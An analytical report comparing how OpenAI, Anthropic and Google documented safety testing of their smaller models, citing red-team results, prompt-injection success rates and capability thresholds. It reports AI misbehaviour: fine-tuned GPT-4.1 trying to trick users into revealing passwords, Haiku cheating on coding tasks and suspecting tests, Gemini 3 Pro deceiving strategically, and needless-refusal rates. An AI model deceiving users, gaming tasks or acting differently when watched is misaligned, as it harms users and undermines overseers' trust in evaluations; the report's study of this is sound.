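Outside testers concentrated on behaviour, and most tested only the full-sized model. *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025), by the security company SplxAI, came first, eight days after the launch. SplxAI set up a financial-adviser chatbot, gave it detailed rules that included a fake administrator password and payment token, and ran more than 1,000 attacks against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacks fell into 11 categories, from phishing and data theft to profanity and talk of competitors.

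SplxAI concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow intentional misuse, but its account is slightly inconsistent about which rules produced that figure. The summary reports more than twice as many failures for GPT-4.1 as for GPT-4o with the original rules, and three times as many after SplxAI edited them to follow OpenAI's advice for the new model. The main text gives the threefold figure for the original rules. Rules written from scratch for GPT-4.1 made the chatbot much more resistant, but Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that this took his team four to five hours.

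SplxAI sells this kind of testing and keeps its full list of attacks private, so nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly. It also wrote the original rules with GPT-4o in mind, which put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, so developers have to spell out prohibitions that GPT-4o would have inferred. The results therefore partly reflect the switch from one model to the other. But many businesses would probably have switched without rewriting their rules, and for them the test was realistic.

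In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on OpenAI's side, but not GPT-4.1 mini or nano. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards, so the results reflect the models more than the finished products. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse in simulated scenarios, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that these three "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model". Anthropic was judging a competitor,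 although it also rated o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. Since o4-mini had a system card and GPT-4.1 did not, the results give no sign that the models OpenAI documented behaved better.

Earlier in 2025, Owain Evans, Jan Betley and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. AiNews reports that when Evans's team did the same to GPT-4.1, the model showed new malicious behaviour, such as trying to trick users into revealing their passwords. It did not do this after training on secure code, which suggests that the insecure examples were responsible and not fine-tuning in general. Betley said, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that GPT-4.1 was much more prone to the effect than GPT-4o. Both descriptions came before the team had published its follow-up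 study, so they are evidence that the problem existed in GPT-4.1 but little evidence of how often it would appear. They also concern an altered model, so an ordinary ChatGPT user would not have met this behaviour, but a developer who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on poor data might have.

Promptfoo, an outside company that makes software for attacking and evaluating language models, ran automated tests in 39 categories on each of the two smaller models. Its *GPT-4.1 mini Security Report* gives mini an average pass rate of 25.9%, and its *GPT-4.1 nano Security Report* gives nano 36.5%. Nano did better in all four broad groups of categories, including trust and safety, where it passed 41% and mini 26%. The averages weight trivial and serious categories equally, and a low pass rate in tests designed to break a model doesn't measure how it treats ordinary users. Nano may have resisted more attacks because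 it was less able to follow complicated instructions, including an attacker's, in which case its higher score reflects limited ability more than good training.

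## Claude Haiku 4.5: a full system card with a shorter test for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic published a 39-page system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, although it judged the model to be short of the frontier, as OpenAI had judged GPT-4.1. The card covers safeguards, safety in autonomous work, alignment, the model's possible welfare, reward hacking (passing a task by a shortcut that defeats its purpose) and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran its usual tests of refusals, bias and attacks on agents, but assessed dangerous capabilities, alignment and welfare less extensively because the model was short of the frontier.

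Haiku 4.5 was a capable model. Anthropic offered it to all users and said it coded as well as Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed.

### How Anthropic settled on ASL-2

Anthropic had released its previous two models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, with the stricter ASL-3 protections, and had to decide whether Haiku 4.5 needed them too. Because Haiku 4.5 belonged to a smaller class of model, Anthropic ran only rule-out evaluations, meant to confirm that it was well below the ASL-3 thresholds in biology and autonomy. The tests were all automated, and Anthropic ran them on several snapshots, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual refusals. It reported results for the snapshot that scored highest on most tests, which did not differ significantly from the released version.

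The main comparison was with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2 in May 2025:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Biological sequences (SeqQA) | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Reading scientific figures (FigQA) | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
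| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges (Cybench) | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

The software problems are a proxy for the autonomy threshold, which concerns engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Both models scored below the 50% mark Anthropic had set. Its policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so the Cybench result could not affect the decision.

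The biology results are less clear. Anthropic counted Haiku 4.5 as clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of five evaluations, treating the first four rows of the table as one evaluation. But on the first long virology task, Haiku 4.5 scored closer to Opus 4.1 (0.85), an ASL-3 model, than to Sonnet 4. Anthropic discounted this because the gain came mainly from designing genetic sequences, and on that part of the second task Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.19, against 0.69 for Sonnet 4. The fifth evaluation tested whether a model could design DNA fragments that get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Both models got full marks on three of its five criteria. On the hardest one, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.5, slightly more than Sonnet 4.5's 0.42, but did not pass reliably.

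A conclusive rule-out requires a model to clearly fail all of these tests, and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic based its conclusion on the results "taken in aggregate" and on the model's similarity to Sonnet 4, so any mistake in classifying Sonnet 4 would carry over. The conclusion still seems reasonable. As a precaution, Anthropic also ran its tests for ASL-4, the next level up, and Haiku 4.5 scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on every one. But the section gives a numerical threshold only for the software problems and refers readers to the Sonnet 4.5 card for the rest, so readers can't tell from this card alone how far below the biology thresholds the model was.

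Testing Haiku 4.5 separately also let Anthropic avoid giving it the same ASL-3 protections as Sonnet 4.5, which would have been the cautious choice if Anthropic had relied on Sonnet 4.5's results.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming and no uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task. It gave low priority to tests that recent models had saturated. Government partners had tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release, but Anthropic did not arrange such testing for Haiku 4.5 because it was not a frontier model. The card's only third-party assessment is a benchmark that Gray Swan ran on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

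The alignment assessment was also less extensive. Anthropic ran one sabotage test from a larger set and reported only a few welfare measures. Unlike with Sonnet 4.5, it did no white-box interpretability work, which examines a model's internal activity as well as its answers.

That last omission matters because Haiku 4.5 often suspected that it was being tested, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. In the main alignment assessment, Sonnet 4.5 played the users and tools in simulated scenarios and graded 830 transcripts. Haiku 4.5 openly speculated about being tested in about 9% of them, somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 and over three times as often as Opus 4.1.

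The problem was worse in a separate set of tests built around three extreme scenarios, in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 voiced its suspicions so often that Anthropic did not trust the results and withheld the full figures. The company disclosed only that the model had behaved almost perfectly, with a few edge cases.

Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Haiku 4.5's evaluation awareness was hiding urgent problems. It cited the model's more limited abilities, Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour since release, and the encouraging interpretability results for "the similar Claude Sonnet 4.5". It was therefore using the larger model as a reference model, but its evidence that the two were similar came largely from behavioural scores, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

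In its launch post, Anthropic called Haiku 4.5 "our safest model yet" because of its low rate of misaligned behaviour. The system card more cautiously describes a slight improvement over Sonnet 4.5 as likely, and adds that Anthropic was not confident in such fine comparisons because it was uncertain about evaluation awareness.

### Where Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 differed

Some of the behavioural results were nearly the same for both models, while others differed in ways that Sonnet 4.5's card could not have revealed:

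| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 99.38% | 99.29% |
| Uneven treatment of political views, standard mode | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Uneven treatment of political views, both modes | 10% | 3.3% |
| Questions about social groups where the text gives the answer | 71.2% | 82.2% |
| Cheating on coding tasks chosen to tempt it | 6% | 1% |
| Cheating on impossible tasks | 30% | 53% |
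| Hidden instructions resisted while using a computer | 72.2% | 78.0% |
| The same, with extra filters | 92.4% | 82.6% |

The difference in overall rates in the first row is within the margin of error, but the two models handled some of the most dangerous subjects differently. Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 occasionally answered questions about biological and radiological weapons with high-level information, apparently assuming an academic purpose. When testers asked how to synthesise the smallpox virus, it gave long caveats and then a theoretical outline, whereas Haiku 3.5 had refused outright. Anthropic judged the outline far too vague to be harmful but said it was working on more consistent refusals. Haiku 3.5 was also overcautious, refusing 4.26% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.02% for Haiku 4.5.

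For the political test, Anthropic asked for arguments for opposing views on an issue and compared the length, tone and hedging of the two answers. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did equally well in standard mode, but Haiku 4.5 did worse with extended thinking, an optional mode in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. Haiku 4.5's rate of uneven answers in that mode was about 15% and Sonnet 4.5's about 1%, assuming the two modes count equally in the average. Most of the earlier models Anthropic had tested did not become less even-handed with extended thinking. Haiku 4.5's lapses were mostly in hedging and length, and they favoured the left on some issues and the right on others.

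Test results for Haiku 4.5 led Anthropic to rewrite, before launch, the extra instructions that Claude Code, its programming tool, can give the model to discourage misuse. With the original instructions, Haiku 4.5 refused 96% of malicious requests, up from 69% without them, but it helped with only 81% of legitimate security requests, down from 89%. With the rewritten instructions, it refused 99% of the malicious requests and helped with 88% of the legitimate ones. Sonnet 4.5 still helped with 93% of the legitimate requests under the original instructions, so tests on that model alone would have given Anthropic much less reason to make the change.

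### Lower-cost models in 2026

Anthropic kept publishing cards for its cheaper models, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. The card for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, is about 145 pages long. Anthropic again ran only automated biological tests because it judged that Sonnet 5 did not advance the capability frontier. It also shortened the welfare assessment.

The tests served a different purpose this time, because Anthropic had ruled out the need for stronger protections on Haiku 4.5 but treated Sonnet 5 as having reached CB-1. CB-1 is the current policy's counterpart to the ASL-3 weapons threshold, but it covers only known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Sonnet 5 had reached the threshold, and applied the matching filters and security anyway. Skipping human trials is easier to defend for Sonnet 5, because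 the CB-1 protections would already be in place if the model turned out to be more dangerous than its scores suggested.

Sonnet 5 is also evidence that smaller models don't always behave better. It improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures but did worse than Anthropic's recent larger models, whereas Anthropic had reported that Haiku 4.5 did better than larger models.

Lighter treatment did not depend on a model's size. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, a large model, Anthropic began its risk assessment by saying that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general sale.

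Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed in September and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that the new Haiku costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, although it splits the same text into about 25% more tokens. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* that it comes close to Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's benchmarks.

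For both models, Anthropic drew on the results of a larger one, Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds, which cover new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and the automation of top-level research, so Anthropic reasoned that a less capable model could not have reached them either. Google had similarly relied on a larger model's results for Gemini 3 Flash, but Anthropic also tested its smaller models in these areas and summarised what it found.

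The inference is stronger for Haiku 5.5 than for Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 scored well below Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability, whereas Sonnet 5.5 came close to it, with 167.93 against 169.12. The argument for Sonnet 5.5 therefore depends on Opus 5.5 itself being comfortably below the thresholds. Haiku 5.5 had one unexpected strength, which was that it predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both much more capable models. But it struggled to design new sequences from those predictions, so Anthropic did not change its conclusion.

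Anthropic treated Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1. Within a year, its smallest model had gone from having lighter protections than its larger models to having the same chemical and biological safeguards as Opus 5. Anthropic again used only automated tests because the model was "not at the frontier". Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher on four of these tests, but lower than Opus 5.

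The behavioural results still varied between sizes. Working as a coding agent, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful requests and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. In a test of hidden instructions, attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5, compared with 83.2% against Haiku 4.5. Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness appeared when it operated a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time. Anthropic recommends the model for browser use, which is closely related work, so a customer who saw only Opus 5.5's figure could badly underestimate the risk.

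### Which models a Risk Report must cover

Anthropic's 2025 policy called for model cards for significant new models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions system cards but does not commit the company to publishing one for each release. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic says it publishes one "with each major model release". Like OpenAI's "major deployments", this wording leaves the company room to decide which releases count.

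Anthropic's firm commitment is now to publish Risk Reports, with no exception for small models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, required each report to cover every model that was publicly available when the report was published. In July, version 3.4 moved the cut-off to a date up to 30 days before publication. Reports must also cover models used only internally if Anthropic determines that they pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. A Risk Report may therefore have to cover a small public model but not a stronger internal one.

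Anthropic must set out the evidence about each in-scope model's capabilities and behaviour, and the protections around that model. The same policy's recommendations for the whole industry allow a developer to write one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. Risk Reports deal with catastrophic risks, so they do not replace a system card's results on matters such as political balance or needless refusals.

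Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis of a new public model only if the model is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. A cheaper model in an existing family will seldom meet that condition, so its analysis can wait for the next regular report. The second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Sonnet 5 was on sale by then, but Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were not. Reports can be up to six months apart, so Anthropic could wait until February 2027 to cover those two models. Until it does, readers who want Anthropic's account of their risks have to rely on the models' system cards.

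## Gemini Flash: from relying on the Pro model's results to a report of its own

Google sells Gemini 3 in three main sizes. Pro is the largest, Flash is faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite is cheaper still. Each Flash and Flash-Lite model in the series has a model card with its own behavioural results. Until August 2026, however, Google relied on its tests of a Pro model to assess their dangerous capabilities. By then the newest Flash model outperformed that Pro model on every benchmark Google published for both.

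### Late cards in 2025

Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available on 5 February 2025 but dated its model card 15 April, ten weeks later. Google was also late with the card for its most capable model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March without one. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still had not published one. Fortune treated this as an apparent breach of promises to governments, including Google's promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Google dated the 2.0 Flash card six days after Fortune's article.

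Gemini 2.5 Flash followed in preview on 17 April. Google later covered it in a technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), together with 2.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. In the introduction, Google says that safety results for the 2.5 family as a whole stayed robust while the models became much more helpful than earlier generations.

With Gemini 3, Google began publishing cards more promptly and stating in each one which model's results it was relying on:

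| Model | Card published | Reference model | Google's reason | Extra tests mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | less capable | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | less capable | none |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | no material increase in the framework's domains | cybersecurity |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | no material increase in the framework's domains | cybersecurity |
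| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | no material increase in the framework's domains | none |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | none | not applicable | full assessment |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | no material increase in the framework's domains | none |

### Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash

The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) presents Google's evidence on the first reference model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google ran its full set of early warning evaluations, which test for the specific capabilities behind each Critical Capability Level, and found that the model had reached none of these thresholds.

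The cybersecurity tests show how the alert threshold works. Google first used 12 hard challenges, each covering a single step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. It allowed 10 to 200 attempts and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and this put it above the alert threshold. Google then tried 13 new challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish. The model completed none, so Google concluded that it was still below the critical level.

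Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's ability to do machine-learning research with RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks that take a person several hours. It ran five of the seven tasks, because the other two needed internet access, and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each. Scores are relative to a human-written solution. The model did better than its predecessors, but its overall score was still "substantially below" the alert threshold. Experts who questioned the model about weapons found that it mostly saved time compared with a web search. In a study of 610 people, the model was not measurably better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at changing participants' beliefs or behaviour.

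Some of this evidence already came from an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro rather than the final one. Google used the earlier version for its full weapons tests, its tests of stealth and situational awareness, and the outside testing. It then reasoned that the final version was not materially more capable, and ran a few further weapons tests as a precaution.

A month later Google DeepMind extended the argument to Gemini 3 Flash. It reasoned that Flash was unlikely to reach a critical level because it was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", which had reached none. This was reasonable, since if Pro could not complete a single simulated attack, a weaker model built on it probably could not either.

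The inference did not establish whether Gemini 3 Flash had reached an alert threshold. Google also reported that the model "significantly outperforms" Gemini 2.5 Pro on a range of benchmarks, and 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think had been the first Gemini models to reach the alert threshold for cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Flash may well have reached it too, but the card gives no result for that threshold and mentions no cybersecurity test.

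Lower capability is also weak evidence of how a model tends to behave. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth. That reasoning also applies to a weaker model, but the weaker model may not have the same tendency to deceive. Users of Gemini 3 Flash would have reason to want to know whether it does.

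### Gemini 3.1 Pro becomes the reference model

Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced 3 Pro in February 2026 and became the reference model for the next four cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode, which has the model reason for longer. Like 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, but it reached no others.

It had improved noticeably at machine-learning research. Its average score on RE-Bench was 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, which was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model, it cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google still placed the model below the alert threshold but did not give the threshold's value in the card, so readers can't tell how close the model came to it.

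In the same card, Google explains why it doesn't test every model in full. The alert thresholds are supposed to provide a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This argument can cover a later model that is stronger than the one tested, as long as progress is no faster than Google expected when it set the threshold. It doesn't work for cybersecurity, where Gemini models had already crossed the alert threshold, so Google ran additional tests in that area on 3.1 Pro and later on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash.

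Google DeepMind did not publish a separate framework report for Gemini 3.1 Pro at the time. The model's card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more detail, and in late July 2026 the company's frontier safety page still listed only that report. The public evidence behind four Flash and Flash-Lite cards was therefore a summary table with a few sentences on each kind of risk.

The first of the four was easy to justify. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) again gave the reason that the model was less capable. Flash-Lite's tokens cost an eighth as much as 3.1 Pro's. In results that Google published later, Flash-Lite scored 22.0% to Pro's 42.6% on MLE-Bench, the set of machine-learning competitions that OpenAI had used to assess o3-mini, and 31.0% to Pro's 73.8% on a test of coding through a command line.

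Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) gave a different reason. It said that Gemini 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance "with respect to Frontier Safety". Google no longer described the Flash model as less capable than the Pro model. The additional cybersecurity tests found Gemini 3.5 Flash below the critical level.

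### Gemini 3.6 Flash against its reference model

Google launched three models together on 21 July 2026 (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*). Gemini 3.5 Pro was still delayed (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival*), so Google had no newer Pro model to compare them with and kept using the five-month-old results for 3.1 Pro.

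Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) contains benchmark scores for the new model and for its reference model. The last column below comes from the card for the smaller model launched the same day, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026):

| Test | 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 63.9% | 49.7% | 42.6% | 39.2% |
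| Long software projects (DeepSWE) | 49% | 37% | 12% | not given |
| Varied coding tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 58.7% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Coding through a command line (Terminal-bench 2.1) | 78.0% | 76.2% | 73.8% | 54.0% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 83.0% | 78.4% | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Office work (GDPVal-AA, a rating) | 1421 | 1349 | 965 | 1140 |
| Interpreting charts, without tools | 85.2% | 84.2% | 83.3% | 74.5% |
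| Finding details in long texts (128,000 tokens) | 91.8% | 77.3% | 84.9% | 72.2% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten measures in Google's table, eight of which appear here. Its score was one and a half times 3.1 Pro's on MLE-Bench and four times 3.1 Pro's on DeepSWE. It was also cheaper, at $1.50 per million input tokens against $2.00, and $7.50 per million output tokens against $12.00. Even 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on nine of the ten.

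Yet Google stated in the 3.6 card that the model had no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" compared with 3.1 Pro in the areas its framework covers, which include machine-learning research. Google also described 3.1 Pro as its most generally capable model at the time. This may still have been true, because the table leans towards coding, agents and long documents and omits tests of general knowledge, where a larger model usually has an advantage. But the table gives little reason to treat the Pro model as an upper limit for machine-learning work.

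Google can answer part of this objection. It does not use public benchmarks as its threshold tests, and in its framework it describes early warning evaluations as the "most direct evidence" of whether a model has reached a threshold. The thresholds for machine-learning research are also very high. One is the ability to do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The other requires that the model has already substantially accelerated AI progress. A model could do very well in competitions, which have a defined problem and a score to improve, and still be far from either threshold.

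"Material" also has a narrower meaning in the framework than in ordinary use. Google defines a material increase as one that it believes could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable, for instance by taking the model past a critical level. Under that definition, a 21-point gain on MLE-Bench is not material if Google believes the model is still well below that level. But the model card doesn't include the definition, and many readers would take Google's statement to mean that the two models were about equally capable.

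It is unclear how Google reached its conclusion about machine-learning research. Its check for material changes includes general benchmarks, and scores on the most relevant ones had risen sharply. Google may also run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations at this stage. The "assessments" it mentions in the 3.6 card could have included them, but it gave no RE-Bench score for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A score to compare with 3.1 Pro's 1.27 would have been far better evidence than the statement alone. Google ran more cybersecurity tests but reported only that the model was below the critical level.

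It is also debatable whether the framework automatically required a full assessment of Gemini 3.6 Flash. New frontier models need one, and Google defines these partly as models whose general agentic and reasoning abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", which seems to describe 3.6 Flash. But Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, and a new version needs only the lighter check. Google says 3.6 Flash is based on 3.5 Flash, which was based on 3 Flash, which was based on 3 Pro. It doesn't disclose whether any of these steps involved a new foundational run, so outsiders can't tell which rule applied.

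Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite equalled 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro and had a higher rating for office work, but scored lower on the other measures for which Google published both scores. Google could probably have justified relying on 3.1 Pro's results by calling 3.5 Flash-Lite less capable, as it had with 3.1 Flash-Lite. Instead, it used the same wording as for 3.6 Flash, including the remark that the model excels at agents and coding. Google mentioned no additional cybersecurity test, although its stated reason for testing 3.6 Flash, that earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold, applied equally to 3.5 Flash-Lite.

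### Gemini 3.7 Flash: a full assessment

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, 23 days after 3.6 Flash, and this time it did not rely on a Pro model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) contains results for the model in every area of the framework. Google found that it had reached no Critical Capability Level and no Tracked Capability Level, the lower kind of threshold that the company had introduced in April. It had reached two alert thresholds:

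| Area | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | below alert threshold | alert threshold reached |
| Cybersecurity | alert threshold reached | alert threshold reached |
| Harmful manipulation | below alert threshold | below alert threshold |
| Machine-learning research | below alert threshold | below alert threshold |

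On weapons, the model gave experts a modest advantage over what they could find on the web. Some experts got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both scenarios Google tested. Google kept the model below the critical level because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. The need for steering matters because the critical level concerns help for people with low to medium resources, who may not know what to ask.

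The weapons results are a little hard to reconcile. Google was reasonably confident that the model was below the tracked level, because the model lacked the depth needed to complete the most important scenarios. Yet some experts had obtained usable information for complete scenarios, and the model had reached the early warning for the higher, critical level. The two assessments may use different scenarios, or Google may have given more weight to what the model offers without expert steering, but it is not clear from the card which explanation is right.

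The Flash model did better than 3.1 Pro, the old reference model, on one of the safety evaluations in Google's own framework as well as on public benchmarks. The two were about equal at stealth, but the Flash model was stronger at situational awareness and could correctly work out when it was in a test. It could not get around the restrictions of the test environment.

Google was probably not wrong to rely on 3.1 Pro's results for the earlier Flash models where the critical levels are concerned. Gemini 3.7 Flash improved on 3.6 Flash in nearly every benchmark and still reached none of the critical levels. It was also below the alert threshold for machine-learning research, because it could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a research project without human help. This supports Google's view that the large gains on MLE-Bench and DeepSWE did not bring 3.6 Flash near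 that threshold.

The weapons result is less reassuring. Google's last full assessment had put 3.1 Pro below the alert threshold and its next one put 3.7 Flash above it, so either 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash may have crossed it in between. Gemini 3.6 Flash was not far behind 3.7 Flash on the two biology benchmarks in the 3.7 card, scoring 76.1% against 82.1% on practical research tasks and 41.2% against 43.5% on the harder half of a set of bioinformatics problems. Google had said only that 3.6 Flash was unlikely to reach a critical level, which could be true even if the model had reached the alert threshold.

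But Google's threshold has changed over time. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons in 2025, and at first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Google then revised its framework to focus more on real-world harm and judged that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, was below the alert threshold. It revised the framework again between the assessments of 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, so some of the apparent change between those two models could come from how Google assessed them.

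Google does not explain in the card why it chose this model for a full assessment. Benchmark gains don't fully explain the choice, since Gemini 3.7 Flash gained about 17 points over 3.6 Flash on DeepSWE, while 3.6 Flash had gained 37 over 3.1 Pro without prompting a full assessment. Time may have been a factor, since Google says it tests models at fixed intervals as well as after large jumps in capability, and six months had passed since it assessed 3.1 Pro. The delay to 3.5 Pro also left Google without a newer large model to test. By then, Google was also selling Flash as nearly equal to Pro, with "Pro-level agentic capabilities" according to Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini 3.7 Flash*.

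Google DeepMind published the detailed evidence after the release. When it first published the 3.7 card, it promised a framework report "shortly", and a later version of the card links to the *Gemini 3.7 Frontier Safety Framework Report*. The model was already in wide use before the report came out. From launch day it powered Gemini Spark, an agent that works around the clock on a user's behalf and, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, is available to subscribers in more than 160 countries. Google did release the model with updated safeguards against misuse for weapons and hacking.

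### Gemini 3.8 Flash relies on another Flash model

Gemini 3.8 Flash arrived on 2 September, three weeks after the previous model (Li, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Flash rolling out three weeks after last release*). Google returned to its pre-August approach in *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), but with 3.7 Flash as the reference model. It found no material increase in the framework's areas and concluded that the new model was unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level.

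In some ways this is a better comparison than the one between 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro. The reference model is the immediate predecessor, and Google based the new model on it. The assessment was only three weeks old and covered the tracked levels, which did not exist when Google assessed 3.1 Pro.

But the reference model was closer to the critical levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached one alert threshold and 3.7 Flash had reached two, so there was less margin for an unnoticed improvement, even a small one. Google had responded to the cybersecurity alert threshold by running new tests in that area on both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. The 3.8 card mentions no additional tests on cybersecurity or weapons. Google may have run some as part of its check for material changes, but if the safety buffer is the reason for not testing every model, these tests are most important for a model that follows one above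 the alert threshold.

### What the cards show about behaviour

Google tested the behaviour of each Flash and Flash-Lite model rather than relying on Pro's results. It ran automated safety tests, and specialists outside the development team tried to provoke harmful output. Every model met Google's launch requirements for child safety. From 3.5 Flash onwards, the specialists also compared each model with 3.1 Pro on problems outside Google's strict policies and found no egregious concerns.

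As in the 3 Flash card, Google gives the automated results only as changes from an earlier model, which makes them difficult to use. A lower figure is better in every column except tone, which measures how the model responds on sensitive subjects:

| Model | Compared with | Unsafe text | Unsafe text, many languages | Needless refusals | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −10.4 | +3.8 |
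| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 | +8.9 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 | −3.31 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 | −0.47 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −14.41 | +14.59 |
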